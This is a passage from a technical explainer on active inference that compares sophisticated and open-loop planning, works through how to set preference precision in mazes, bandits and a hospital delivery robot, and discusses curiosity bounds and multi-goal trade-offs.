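The second experiment ran 100 episodes with a slightly smaller penalty on the cue. Sophisticated inference gave similar figures (100% and 95%), but the open-loop planner did much worse, reading the cue in 55% of episodes and reaching the goal in 12%. Failing to read the cue can't fully explain the low success rate, because the open-loop agent mostly failed even after reading it, whereas in the first experiment it nearly always succeeded once it had done so. Nuijten and de Vries don't explain this difference, so the 12% is weak evidence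 about the value of looking, and the 55% and the 66% are better evidence.

Both experiments also included a planner without information terms whose later actions could depend on the state it reached. It never read the cue, whereas the closed-loop planner in the worked example looks for purely instrumental reasons. The difference is probably due to what the planned actions could depend on. In the first experiment they depended on the agent's state but not on the context, so reading the cue could not improve them. In the second they depended on the context too, but as the equations are written they did so whether or not the agent had read the cue. Neither planner could represent that it would know the context only if it read the cue. Wei describes a well-known shortcut with the same flaw, QMDP, which plans as if the hidden state will be visible from the next step on and so never gathers information.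 Instrumental value appears only when later actions depend on what the agent will have observed.

### Sophisticated inference, step by step

Sophisticated inference has this property because it plans over beliefs. "Sophisticated" is a term from economics for having beliefs about beliefs, one's own included. In *Sophisticated Inference*, Friston and colleagues define the score of an action recursively:

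G(action now) = risk + ambiguity + E[G(next action)].

The expectation runs over the observations the agent might make and over what it would then do. The planner works as follows.

1. Starting from its present beliefs, it predicts the next state and observation for each available action, and scores the action's own risk and ambiguity.
2. For each plausible observation, it updates its beliefs as if it had really made that observation.
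3. From each updated belief it scores the next set of actions in the same way, and continues to the planning horizon.
4. It turns the scores at each future point into probabilities of acting, with low G more probable.
5. It averages the future scores over those actions and observations, and adds the average to the score of the action that led there.

In the cue example, the agent imagines two possible beliefs in step 2, one for each context it could become certain of. In step 3 it finds a good arm for each belief, and in step 5 it counts the value of those arms toward the value of observing the cue.

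Step 4 introduces a small dependence on λ, because the agent expects to choose with the same softness later as it does now. With γ = 1 and a very flat preference, it expects to pick an arm almost at random even after reading the cue. The expected utility of looking is positive only when λ is above about 0.32. Below that, the agent still looks, but only for the information.

Friston and colleagues compared planning depths in a T-maze with a 95% reliable cue that they had made mildly aversive, with a penalty of 1 nat. The rat that planned two moves ahead went to the cue until, after about a dozen trials, it had learned which side was baited. The rat that planned one move ahead stayed at the centre and learned nothing, because the cue's 0.495 nats of information didn't outweigh the penalty. The comparison varies planning depth, so it doesn't isolate the effect of closed-loop planning. Open-loop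 and closed-loop planning are the same for a one-step planner because it has no later action to adapt.

### What the search costs

The number of branches multiplies at every step. In an 8 × 8 grid maze with five actions, Friston and colleagues count 64 × 5 branches per step, which gives about 10¹⁰ paths at a horizon of four and 10¹⁵ at a horizon of six. Their planner evaluated only several hundred paths, in a few hundred milliseconds on a personal computer, because it dropped any action or outcome with a probability below 1/16. A rat that knew the whole maze needed a horizon of four to take the shortest route to its target. With a horizon of three or less, it got stuck behind a barrier close to the target.

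Pruning works well when the agent's beliefs are fairly exact, but it can bring back the problem that deep planning solves. The planner must decide whether to follow a branch before searching it, so it judges the first action largely by its immediate score. In the cue example at γ = 1, the immediate score gives the cue a probability below 1/16 once λ exceeds about 12. A planner that prunes the cue on that basis never evaluates what the cue would have made possible. Sharper preferences widen the gaps between scores, so the same threshold prunes more branches.

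Factorisation can also reduce the computation needed for planning. For a T-maze with five locations and a horizon of four, the full table that Nuijten and colleagues optimise has 180,256 entries, and it grows exponentially with the horizon. Splitting the table into one factor per time step makes the growth linear. This let them plan 20 steps ahead in the key-and-door grid world, where the tabular implementations of open-loop planning and sophisticated inference couldn't run. The cue results suggest, though, that the factors must still let later actions depend on what the agent has learned.

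*Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (2026) proposes a planner that compares the open-loop and closed-loop values at each imagined belief and uses the closed-loop value only if it is better by more than a threshold. In the cue example, the open-loop value is 0 and the closed-loop value is 0.6, so the planner would count the cue's benefit with a threshold of 0.5 but not with a threshold of 0.7.

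### Information gain as a substitute for planning

If closed-loop planning requires a lot of computation, an open-loop planner with an information bonus might be a reasonable replacement. Wei analyses this idea most directly. Taking G as given, Wei asks how much reward an agent loses by minimising it, compared with a Bayes-optimal agent, which maximises expected reward and accounts for everything it will be able to learn. The agents differ in two ways.

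| Agent | What it scores at each step | Do imagined observations update its beliefs? |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | Utility | Yes |
| Plain open-loop | Utility | No |
| Standard active inference | Utility and information gain | No |
| Sophisticated inference | Utility and information gain | Yes |

The plain open-loop agent undervalues actions that would inform it. Wei proves that the value it misses at each step is at most a constant times the square root of twice the information gain, so it misses nothing when there is nothing to learn. Adding information gain to the score pushes the agent towards the informative actions it had undervalued.

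The main theorem bounds the loss of reward over an unlimited future in which later rewards count for less, by a discount factor δ per step:

loss (plain open-loop) ≤ ε/(1 − δ) + (C + 1)δRI/(1 − δ)²

loss (standard active inference) ≤ the same − (C + 1)I/(1 − δ)

Here I is the average information gain along the Bayes-optimal agent's path, R is the largest reward in a single step, ε measures how far the open-loop agent's choices fall short along that path, and C limits how far the agents can stray from it. The bonus lowers the bound only slightly, by removing a fraction (1 − δ)/(δR) of the second term. This fraction is about 5% when δ = 0.95 and R = 1. R is a log preference, so it grows with λ. With utilities of at most 1 and λ = 4, the fraction falls to 1.3%.

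The theorem also needs strong conditions. The agent must know the model. Its preferences must be sharp enough that, on average along the Bayes-optimal path, a new observation raises pragmatic value by at least as much as it lowers the information still to be gained. The active inference agent's choices must be no worse, by the measure ε, than the plain open-loop agent's, a condition that assumes part of what one would like to prove. And every action in every situation the agents meet must yield at least 2 nats of information, which is impossible in the rat's maze, where an observation yields at most 1.95 nats. Wei calls the assumptions conservative and points out that in many environments the value of information soon falls to zero, after which all the agents behave almost alike. Even when all the conditions hold, limiting how badly the agent can do doesn't prove that it does better. The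 theorem supports the idea that epistemic value can stand in for closed-loop planning, but it doesn't show that the substitution is a good one in a given task.

The cue example doesn't meet these conditions, but it is simple enough to check exactly. The cue improves the later choice by 0.8, so it is worth reading if the agent gives up less than 0.8 in reward to do so. The open-loop planner from the first table will give up as much as 0.325/λ, which equals 0.8 only at λ = 0.41. At λ = 0.2 it would give up as much as 1.6, twice the cue's benefit, and at λ = 4 no more than 0.08. The right λ depends on the task. If the stakes double, it halves to 0.20. If the arms become perfectly reliable, the cue's instrumental value rises to 1, but the planner won't give up any reward for it at any positive λ, because a guess now reveals the context as fully as the cue does. Information gain counts what the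 agent learns even when the agent learns it too late to improve its choice.

Wei advises specifying preferences so that cumulative reward outweighs cumulative information. Checking this exactly would require the Bayes-optimal policy, which the designer usually doesn't have, so Wei suggests making the differences in reward sufficiently large. Otherwise, the information bonus could distract the agent. Being more certain is generally worth more when only reward counts, but an information bonus is worth most when the agent is uncertain, so it can draw the agent towards situations with a lot to learn and little reward to gain.

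This advice suits sophisticated inference better than open-loop planning. Sophisticated inference already includes the instrumental value of information, and its epistemic term is added to that value. If the designer wants only reward, the added term can help only by compensating for errors in the planner or its model, and a high λ removes it. An open-loop planner leaves out the instrumental value, so the epistemic term serves as a substitute, which a high λ also removes.

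### What the limit of sharp preferences guarantees

In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) consider problems with a finite horizon, known transition probabilities and exact inference about hidden states. They write the agent's preferences as proportional to exp(βR), where β plays the part of λ. They prove that in the limit of infinitely sharp preferences, as β goes to infinity, every action sequence that minimises G also maximises expected reward. Among sequences that tie on reward, the agent picks those that keep the most future states open and lead to the least ambiguous observations.

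In the cue example, the best fixed sequence of actions is to guess, which has an expected utility of 0, and the agent selects it in the limit. If later actions can depend on what the agent observes, the best plan is to read the cue and follow it, which is worth 0.6. Da Costa and colleagues use a stricter standard, Bellman optimality, which requires the best action in every situation the agent could reach. They show that in the limit, standard active inference meets this standard for a horizon of one step but not in general for longer horizons. Sophisticated inference meets it for any finite horizon, because in the limit it coincides with backward induction, which solves the last decision first and works back. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) restates the result and also attributes it to the recursion.

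Backward induction evaluates an action using only what the agent would actually do afterwards. The standard scheme adds up the probabilities of all sequences that begin with that action, including ones the agent would later abandon. This can shift the break-even point. Suppose the policy list for the cue example has two sequences that start with the cue and one that starts with each arm. The cue then remains the most probable first move up to λ = 5.1 at γ = 1, but only up to λ = 1.8 at γ = 16. The agent is more likely to choose the cue simply because the list contains more ways to continue after it.

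The limit is sufficient for reward maximisation but often not necessary. In the cue example, a closed-loop planner that will follow the cue makes the reward-maximising choice at every positive λ. More generally, a finite λ is enough if the best plan beats the others by some fixed amount of utility and the possible information is finite. The conditions on knowledge are harder to relax. Da Costa and colleagues note that the published version of sophisticated inference doesn't generally perform exact inference, so how well it maximises reward depends on how accurate its beliefs are. They still expect it to "vastly outperform" the standard scheme in most reward tasks. The Reactivity Maze results fit that expectation, but the two schemes tied in the deterministic T-maze.

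### When sharp preferences suppress exploration

Sharp preferences thus stop some planners from seeking some kinds of information. The next table gives the precision above which the agent stops looking in several variations of the cue example.

| Planner and cue | Agent stops looking above λ of about |
|---|---|
| One step ahead | 1.6 |
| Open-loop, two steps, information counted once | 1.6 |
| Open-loop, two steps, no updating between steps | 3.5 |
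| Closed-loop, two steps | No limit |
| Closed-loop, pruning at 1/16 on immediate scores | 12 |
| Closed-loop, cue price raised from 0.2 to 0.9 | 3.3 |
| Closed-loop, cue about an irrelevant yes-or-no fact | 3.5 |

The last two rows hold however well the agent plans. A cue that lowers utility by 0.9 and improves the later choice by 0.8 is a net loss, so only curiosity can justify it. A cue about something that affects neither arm has no instrumental value. The other limits come from the planner. A closed-loop planner also needs a horizon long enough to include both the observation and the choice it improves. If that choice lies one step beyond the horizon, the agent treats a vital cue like an irrelevant one.

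Learning an unknown environment is the hardest case, because the benefit of knowing how the world works may come many episodes later. In *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) trained agents from scratch on four control problems with sparse rewards, such as swinging up a pendulum. Removing the information terms corresponds to the limit of sharp preferences. Without them, the agent failed to reach the goal in its tenth episode on three of the four problems, although an agent acting at random did reach it. Like Waldeck's planner, this one holds its beliefs about the model's parameters fixed while it plans, so it can't account for how learning from one action would improve later ones. The failure therefore shows the effect of removing epistemic value from this planner. A planner that foresaw its own learning over a long enough horizon would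 have a reason to explore even with very sharp preferences, but running one exactly is computationally infeasible on problems of this size.

Lowering λ and improving the planner therefore fix an agent that ignores a useful cue in different ways. Lowering λ to 1 makes the open-loop agent read the cue, but it will then also give up as much as 0.69 units of utility to learn an irrelevant yes-or-no fact. A closed-loop planner at λ = 10 reads the useful cue and gives up no more than 0.07 units to learn the irrelevant fact.

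## Choosing how sharp the preferences should be

After choosing a planner, a designer must still choose a value for λ, and published values differ widely. Suppose reward has a utility of +1 and a loss or a missed reward has a utility of −1. On that scale, *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits* (Marković, Stojić and colleagues, 2021) used a λ of 0.1 for some tasks, which makes reward only slightly more probable than no reward (55% against 45%). *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (2025) used a λ of 5 for agents choosing between options with changing payoffs, which puts 99.3% of the probability on reward. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) lists eliciting and validating preferences among the open challenges for active inference.

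### From outcomes to a starting value

A designer can narrow the range of suitable precisions by calculation and then test it. Consider a robot that carries samples to a hospital laboratory. It can set off at once along a familiar route, delivering the sample on time but learning nothing. Or it can first check which of four lifts is working, or whether a side corridor or the canteen is open. Knowing about the lifts and the corridor would speed up later deliveries, but those deliveries lie beyond the planner's horizon.

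1. List the outcomes and give each a utility. Here c is 1 for a delivery on time, 0.5 for a late one and 0 for a lost sample. These numbers make a late delivery exactly as good as an even gamble between arriving on time and losing the sample. If the hospital would refuse that gamble, the late delivery needs a higher utility.
2. Decide whether the preferences apply to observations or to states. A robot with preferences over scanner readings can satisfy them with a false reading, and one with preferences over states can satisfy them with a false belief. The step from states to observations in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* assumes that the agent's approximate beliefs are accurate. This decision comes before λ, because a tuned value may not carry over.
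3. Estimate in nats what each informative action can yield. If the four lifts are equally likely to be the working one, that check yields ln 4 = 1.386 nats. The corridor has an 80% chance of being open, so checking it yields 0.500 nats. The canteen, at even odds, yields 0.693. An unreliable check yields less.
4. Compute the break-even precision λ* for the choices that matter. The checks make a late delivery more likely by 60, 20 and 10 percentage points, so they cost 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05 units of utility. Dividing nats by cost gives a λ* of 4.6 for the lifts, 5.0 for the corridor and 13.9 for the canteen.
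5. Pick a starting λ below the λ* of every check the agent should make and above the λ* of every check it should skip.
6. Sweep λ over several orders of magnitude around that value, with the policy precision γ fixed.
7. For each λ, record the reward, the information gained, and the success rate after a change in the environment.

The robot should check the lifts, which requires a λ below 4.6, and ignore the canteen, which requires one above 13.9. No λ satisfies both conditions, so the robot fails at step 5. Break-even precision measures how many nats an action yields per unit of utility given up, so it can easily be higher for a useless fact than for a useful one that takes more utility to learn. The designer has to leave the canteen out of the information term, or extend the planner's horizon until later deliveries make up for the utility lost to useful checks. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (Li,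 Parashar and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats the hidden quantity the agent should learn about and the weight on learning as separate design decisions.

With the canteen left out, half the smallest λ* is a reasonable starting value. At λ = 2.3, checking the lifts scores 0.69 nats better than setting off at once. The odds in favour of checking are then 2 to 1 at γ = 1 and about 250 to 1 at γ = 8.

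### Sweeping and measuring

A sweep of λ might start with 0.023, 0.23, 2.3, 23 and 230, then cover the best region in steps of a factor of two or three. The designer should keep γ, the planning horizon, the list of policies and the length of the run fixed, because otherwise it's unclear which change produced the result. Marković and colleagues found that the best λ fell as their runs got longer, so a value tuned on short trials may be too high for an agent that will work for months.

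Reward has to be measured in the unscaled units of c, because pragmatic value and G both contain λ and change with it even if behaviour stays the same. A lower G at one setting therefore doesn't mean a better agent. In a simulation, the designer can measure learning by comparing the agent's model with the true one, but a single average over the whole model can mislead. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) simulates an agent with several bodily needs. When the agent commits to relieving one of them, it visits a narrower range of bodily states, and its model of the states it rarely visits barely changes. An average over all states combines these with the states the agent did learn about, so it helps to score visited and unvisited states separately.

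The last measurement, and the easiest to leave out, is how many episodes an agent needs to recover after its route is blocked halfway through the run. An agent with very sharp preferences may find one good route and repeat it, and while nothing changes it will look better than an agent that knows five. The recovery time shows how much the agent with sharp preferences is set back by not having learned other routes.

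### Hard goals, soft goals and intermediate goals

Torresan and colleagues compared sharp and flat preferences in a 3 × 3 grid without obstacles. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the bottom right. It always sees which tile it is on, but at first it doesn't know what its four actions do. It also has no record of its past actions and must infer them from where it has been. Each episode has five time steps, including the starting position, which leaves four moves and 4⁴ = 256 possible policies. Only six of them reach the goal, each with two moves down and two to the right in some order.

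Torresan and colleagues varied the preferences in two ways. Goals were either hard or soft, and the soft ones spread the probability according to distance in tiles from the target. Some agents had one fixed target for the whole episode, while others had a different target at each time step, so that the targets traced a route to the corner. The researchers call the use of changing targets goal shaping, after reward shaping in reinforcement learning. They trained ten agents of each type for 200 episodes.

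| Preferences | How often the agents reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Hard, with intermediate goals | All ten agents in every episode from the eighth on |
| Soft, with intermediate goals | Slower to learn; below 100% in several episodes even after the seventeenth |
| Soft, final goal only | 15% of the time |
| Hard, final goal only | 14.2% of the time |

The last two figures look low because they appear to be shares of all time steps. An agent can't reach the corner until the last of its five steps, so the highest possible share is 20%. On that reading, the agents with soft goals succeeded in about 75% of episodes and those with hard goals in about 71%. This fits the learning curves, in which at least 60% of the agents succeed in most episodes after a sharp drop and recovery around episode 50.

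A gap of four percentage points between two groups of ten agents is weak evidence of a real difference. The gap would be unlikely to arise by chance if all 2,000 episodes per group were independent, but one agent's episodes all depend on the same developing model, so the effective sample size is much closer to ten. If success rates varied between agents with a standard deviation of ten points, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. Torresan and colleagues call the advantage marginal. It also can't be attributed to precision alone, because the groups differed in the utility vector c as well as in λ. The soft goals rewarded being near the corner, and the hard goals didn't. A designer would need about 1,000 independent runs at each setting to distinguish success rates of 75% and 71% with reasonable confidence.

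Intermediate goals have a much larger effect. Agents with intermediate goals settled on a single route and learned less about what their actions do elsewhere in the grid. Agents with only the final goal made more mistakes but eventually discovered all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that this might make these agents more robust if a path were blocked, but they didn't test it.

Intermediate goals therefore suit a designer who knows a good route and expects it to stay open. If the route closes, hard intermediate goals don't help the agent get back to it, because every wrong tile is equally bad. Soft intermediate goals do help, but they make policies harder to rank in a world without randomness. An agent that knows exactly where it will be can't match a target spread over several tiles. In the experiment, the risk of all the policies with soft intermediate goals converged to between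 2 and 4 nats.

### Why a vague forecast can score well

For agents with only a final goal, expected free energy came to favour some policies that never reach the corner over the six that do. The agents had rarely tried these policies, so they predicted the outcomes only vaguely, and the risk term penalised vague predictions only lightly.

The table gives the risk, or divergence between forecast and target, in nats for nine tiles and two targets. The sharp target assigns probability 0.92 to the goal and 0.01 to each other tile. The flat target assigns 0.2 and 0.1.

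| Forecast | Sharp target | Flat target |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to reach the goal | 0.08 | 1.61 |
| Equally likely to be on any tile | 1.91 | 0.03 |
| Certain to be on a wrong tile | 4.61 | 2.30 |

With the sharp target, a vague forecast scores worse than certain arrival at the goal but far better than a certain miss. With the flat target, a vague forecast scores better than both, because a nearly uniform forecast best matches a nearly uniform preference. An agent with the flat target therefore prefers being unsure where it will end up to being sure of reaching its goal.

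For a single step, the size of the goal's share decides the matter. If one of N states is the goal and the rest are equally unattractive, certain arrival beats a uniform forecast only when

λ > (N/(N − 1)) ln N.

For nine tiles the threshold is 2.47, which corresponds to a probability of 0.60 on the goal. The required probability is 0.80 with two states and about 0.5 with very many. A target below the threshold is too soft to work as a useful goal.

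Passing this test isn't enough when the agent adds up risk over several steps. Even a perfect route to the corner passes through three wrong tiles. With the sharp target, its total risk is 3 × 4.61 + 0.08 = 13.9, compared with 4 × 1.91 = 7.6 for four vague forecasts. Hard intermediate goals remove the problem because the right route then matches its target at every step, which lowers its total risk to 0.33.

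Torresan and colleagues recommend soft goals as a way to limit the effect when there are no intermediate goals. Their soft goals help by giving credit for getting closer, not by flattening the target, which makes the comparison worse. If the log preference falls by λ for each tile of distance, the right route beats four vague forecasts once λ exceeds 4.4, compared with 15.8 if only the goal tile counts. A designer who wants soft preferences should therefore grade the utilities by distance or progress and keep λ fairly high, instead of lowering λ on a target that rewards only arrival.

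Two other parts of the agent limited the damage in the experiment. Policy probabilities also depend on how well each policy explains what the agent has observed, and this lowered the probability of the vague policies. The agents also chose each action by adding up the support from all policies, so six good policies together could outweigh a bad one even when it was the most probable. The effect also weakens with experience, because an agent that follows a vague policy learns where it leads and can then forecast its results more precisely. Torresan and colleagues describe this as an implicit drive to explore, on top of the novelty terms. A designer who sets λ by counting only the explicit information terms will therefore get more exploration than the calculation predicts.

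### Precision in bandits

A multi-armed bandit is a good place to study λ because nothing needs planning. The agent repeatedly chooses one of several arms, each with its own unknown probability of reward, and one choice doesn't affect what the next one offers. Marković and colleagues used between 10 and 80 arms. All paid out half the time except the best one, which paid out more often by 5, 10 or 20 percentage points. Their approximate active inference agent picks the arm with the highest value of

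2λμ + 1/(2ν),

where μ is the estimated probability of reward and ν is the number of times the agent has tried the arm, plus two for its prior. The factor of 2 arises because reward has a utility of +1 and no reward −1.

The sweep over λ used 1,000 simulated runs per setting and measured regret, the reward an agent loses by not always choosing the best arm. When the best arm never changed, regret after 10,000 trials was lowest at a λ of around 0.1, or 0.06 in the hardest setting. A rough calculation gives similar values. The agent keeps trying an arm that looks worse than a well-known one by g until ν reaches 1/(4λg). To estimate a reward probability near one half with a standard error of g, it needs about 1/(4g²) trials. The two are equal when λ = g, which gives 0.05 for the smallest gap and 0.1 for the middle one. The calculation ignores the number of arms and the length of the run, so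 it gives only a starting point. These values are far below those in the maze because one trial of a completely unknown arm yields only 0.193 nats of information, and later trials yield progressively less.

In a second set of tasks, the best arm changed at random, on average every 25 to 200 trials, and the best λ was higher, at about 0.5. An exact version of the agent did best at 0.25 when every change also redrew the reward probabilities. A higher λ puts less weight on information, which seems surprising in a changing world. This is probably because the agent partly resets its counts when it infers a likely change, which restores the information bonus without the need for a low λ. Long exploration is also less useful when the best arm will soon change.

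Active inference's performance against two established algorithms, Bayesian upper confidence bound and optimistic Thompson sampling, differed between the two kinds of task. When the best arm was fixed, active inference had lower regret at first but later lost its lead, after about 10,000 trials with 10 arms. Its regret grew faster than the logarithm of the number of trials, which is the rate the best algorithms achieve, because a minority of agents had settled on a wrong arm with great confidence.

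Even a very small share of agents stuck on a wrong arm greatly raises the average regret. With 10 arms and a gap of 0.1, the theoretical minimum regret grows by about 207 between trial 10,000 and trial 1,000,000. A stuck agent adds 99,000 in that time, so one stuck agent in 500 roughly doubles the growth. Agents get stuck because, in the formula, the bonus for an arm depends only on how often the agent has tried it. An arm with unluckily low early rewards therefore stays abandoned unless the estimate for the agent's favourite arm falls. Upper confidence bound avoids this because its bonus for a neglected arm keeps rising.

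When the best arm changed, active inference generally had lower regret than both rivals. An exception was a task with 10 arms and rare changes, where Bayesian upper confidence bound beat the approximate active inference agent and matched the exact one. These results are still reasonably good evidence about λ, but weaker evidence for ranking the algorithms, because Marković and colleagues chose λ by inspecting results on the same kinds of task and did not tune the rivals comparably. They considered the sensitivity to λ a limitation. Because longer runs favoured lower values, they also tried letting λ fall with the logarithm of time, and separately letting the agent learn it, but neither produced logarithmic regret.

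### How much curiosity is enough

More recent theory asks how large the weight on information must be to guarantee good behaviour. In Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, the agent chooses the action x that maximises

βI(x) − E[h].

Here I(x) is the expected information gain and h is the agent's current estimate of regret, which is never negative. The same group's *Pragmatic Curiosity* derives this rule from a preference distribution proportional to exp(−h/β), so β = 1/λ when c = −h.

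The central condition, "sufficient curiosity", requires β to be at least as large as the smallest ratio of expected regret to information gain among the actions available at each step, so that at least one action yields enough information to make up for its expected regret. For the lift check, β must be at least 0.22, the inverse of its break-even precision.

The first theorem concerns learning. It assumes that the agent considers a discrete set of hypotheses that includes the truth, starts with finite uncertainty H₀ and calculates information gain exactly. If sufficient curiosity holds throughout, the expected probability that the agent gives to wrong hypotheses, averaged over T steps, is at most

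β̄H₀/(AT),

where β̄ is the largest β used and A measures how well the agent's actions separate the truth from the alternatives. The bound is loose. With four possible lifts, λ = 2.3 and A = 0.1, it takes about 120 steps to bring the average down to 5%, although one look at the lifts would settle the question.

The condition behind A requires the wrong hypotheses, weighted by the agent's beliefs, to predict more regret from the chosen action than the truth does. This means things must turn out better than the agent expects. A rat that enters the empty arm because it wrongly expects food there violates the condition, even though this is the kind of mistake curiosity should prevent. The robot's safe option, setting off at once, has no regret and yields no information, so it meets the inequality used in the proof at any β. The robot can therefore choose it forever and learn nothing. The theorem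 doesn't rule this out, because A is then zero and the bound is infinite. So a designer can't rely on sufficient curiosity alone, and should apply the ratio only to actions that give the agent information.

The second theorem limits total regret. It applies to an agent that searches for the best value of an unknown smooth function, which it models as a Gaussian process (a standard probability distribution over functions) with Gaussian noise. With high probability,

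R_T ≤ β̄ρ_T + L(√ζ_T + √(2/π))√(CTρ_T) + ΣB_t.

Here ρ_T is the most information that any T observations could provide, L limits how steeply regret changes with the outcome, and B_t is the largest error in the agent's estimate of regret at step t. ζ_T depends on the desired confidence and C on the noise. The curiosity condition must also hold here. With a fixed λ, the first term is ρ_T/λ, so lowering λ to make the agent more curious than the condition requires increases this term, and halving λ doubles it.

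Average regret falls to zero only if the possible information grows slowly enough and the errors B_t shrink to zero. An agent stuck on a wrong arm in a bandit doesn't meet the second condition, because it underestimates the best available reward by a constant amount and the last term therefore grows in proportion to time. The theorem is consistent with what Marković and colleagues saw, but it doesn't provide a fix. Li and colleagues add that the guarantees may be conservative and can weaken when the model is wrong, the environment changes or the agent sees only part of it. Most active inference agents, including the rat in the maze, have this partial view.

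The paper's experiments support the general picture. In a one-dimensional search with β between 0.3 and 6, the smaller values gave the lowest regret as long as they were sufficient. In a simulated chemical plume, sensors that were less informative about the hidden quantity required a larger β, but too large a β made the estimates worse. The paper suggests starting with a moderate β, raising it only if the information term is consistently small, and stopping when the estimates no longer improve. The synthetic tests averaged only five random seeds, so they illustrate the theorems but don't establish specific values for β.

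How β should change over time is less clear. Li and colleagues advise raising it when the expected information gain is small, but also lowering it as the agent becomes more confident. Both conditions hold late in learning, so the two recommendations conflict. The failed schedule of Marković and colleagues followed the first recommendation, since lowering λ amounts to raising β.

*Pragmatic Curiosity* combines the two. Its schedule computes the ratio of expected regret to information gain for each informative action, takes a chosen quantile of these ratios, and multiplies it by a factor that shrinks to zero as the agent's uncertainty disappears. The inverse of the quantile is also a convenient starting λ when there are too many actions to examine one by one. For the lifts and the corridor, the ratios are 0.22 and 0.20, so λ would start at just under 5. This is around the break-even point,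 so a designer who wants the agent to make the checks reliably should choose a lower λ.

Li and colleagues tested the schedule on three monitoring tasks, with eight measurements each and 20 random seeds. The best fixed β was 0.1 for locating a source, 0 for sending a response team where errors had unequal consequences, and 5 for deciding which sources to repair. In terms of λ, these are 10, infinity and 0.2. The pragmatic term in these tasks already measured how much an observation would improve the later decision, which helps explain why a β of 0 could do best. Of the adaptive settings tested, 44% came within 5% of the best result for their task, compared with 20% of the fixed settings. On the repair task, however, a fixed and fairly high β did best, because the agent had to keep investigating weak sources that it thought unlikely. A schedule that lowers β as the agent grows confident gives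 it less reason to do so.

Information-directed sampling, a related method from the bandit literature, has no fixed exchange rate at all. Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, study a version that minimises

Δ^(1/α) / I^(1/α − 1),

where Δ is the expected regret of the next step, I is a measure of information and α lies between 0 and 1. Differentiating the ratio shows that the agent will accept (1 − α)Δ/I units of extra regret for one more nat. It pays more for information when information is scarce or when its present choices are poor, and at α = 1 it pays nothing.

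They tested the method on two coins, one better than the other, in an environment with only two possible states. When both coins are equally informative, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the agent plays. When one coin is fair and flipping it gives the agent no information, regret grows logarithmically, the rate that the agents with a fixed λ failed to reach. But this agent knows both possible sets of odds in advance and the odds never change, whereas the bandit agents had to estimate the payoff of every arm from scratch.

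## Giving several goals different precisions

The laboratory robot has had only one goal so far, delivering its samples. It should also avoid damage, which matters more than any single delivery, and a designer can express this by giving each goal its own precision. The simplest way is to let the preferences factorise. The probability of a combination of outcomes is then the product of a separate probability for each kind of outcome,

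P(o₁, o₂) = P₁(o₁)P₂(o₂), with Pᵢ(oᵢ) = exp(λᵢcᵢ(oᵢ))/Zᵢ.

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the expected free energy of a time step becomes

G = −λ₁E[c₁] − λ₂E[c₂] + ln Z₁ + ln Z₂ − I.

The constants again cancel between policies of equal length, and one nat of information now offsets a loss of 1/λ₁ units of the first goal or 1/λ₂ units of the second.

### A shortcut with a risk of damage

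Suppose a delivery has a utility of 1 and a missed delivery 0, with λ = 1, while damage has a utility of −1 and no damage 0, with λ = 8. On its usual route, the robot delivers 60% of its samples and is never damaged. A shortcut down a loading ramp raises deliveries to 90% but carries a 3% risk of damage. The extra deliveries count 1 × 0.30 = 0.30 nats in the shortcut's favor, and the risk counts 8 × 0.03 = 0.24 nats against it, so the robot takes the shortcut if both routes are equally informative. It would accept a risk of up to 3.75%. If the shortcut yields 0.3 nats more information than the usual route, that limit doubles to 7.5%.

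The robot accepts damage on three trips in 100, even though these preferences make damage about 3,000 times less probable than no damage. This is because λ sets how heavily damage weighs against the robot's other goals, not how often damage should occur. A robot that takes the shortcut 100 times has a 95% chance of being damaged at least once.

The ratio of the two precisions determines how the robot trades one goal against the other, and their overall size determines how it trades both against information. If the designer multiplies both by ten, the robot still prefers the shortcut, by 3.0 nats to 2.4, but it now accepts only 0.375 percentage points of extra risk to gain 0.3 nats of information. To find the ratio, the designer can ask what risk of damage the hospital would accept to turn a guaranteed failure into a guaranteed delivery. A ratio of 8 means accepting a 12.5% risk. If the hospital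 would accept only one in 1,000, the ratio should be 1,000.

Factorised preferences can't express a goal whose value depends on another outcome. If delivery and the condition of the sample have separate preferences, the robot gets full credit for delivery even when the sample is spoilt. The remedy is to group outcomes that interact, give each group joint preferences, and factorise only between groups. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) describes a planner that does this for a task where an object's preferred position depends on its shape. The planner computes risk and ambiguity for each group of observations and adds them up.

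Adding complete scores in this way can count information twice. Suppose the ramp is equally likely to be clear or blocked, and each of two cameras would reveal which. Their scores add up to 1.386 nats, although the robot can learn only 0.693. At λ = 8, it would accept a 17% risk of damage instead of 9% to get the two images.

A missing preference also differs from a flat one. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* treats a missing preference as a preference for whatever the agent predicts, so the risk for that observation is zero and only the ambiguity remains. With a flat preference, where λᵢ = 0, the risk is lowest when the observation is least predictable, and information keeps its full weight. The robot that kept checking whether the canteen was open would therefore stop if the designer removed the preference over that observation, but not if the designer flattened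 it.

### Weight and strict priority

A high precision gives a goal more weight but doesn't always put it first. At any finite λ, a delivery or a piece of information can outweigh a small enough risk of damage.

In a limited task, a very high λ can imitate strict priority. If the damage risks of any two policies are either equal or at least δ apart, and everything else is worth at most M nats, any λ above M/δ gives the lower risk priority. For the robot, a delivery is worth 1 nat and finding the working lift 1.386 nats, so M is 2.386. If unequal risks differ by at least 0.1 percentage points, λ has to exceed about 2,400. The robot would then stay in its charging bay rather than make a trip with a 0.1% risk of damage. A λ this large also causes numerical trouble, because double-precision arithmetic rounds anything below about exp(−745) to zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

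Strict priority in general needs a different decision rule. The agent could first keep only the policies with the lowest risk of damage and then rank those by G. This rule never trades safety for anything, but it lets a tiny difference in estimated risk override any number of deliveries. A cap on risk is usually more practical. The agent discards every policy with a damage risk above some limit ε and ranks the rest by G. With a cap of 1%, it rejects the shortcut however much it would learn there.

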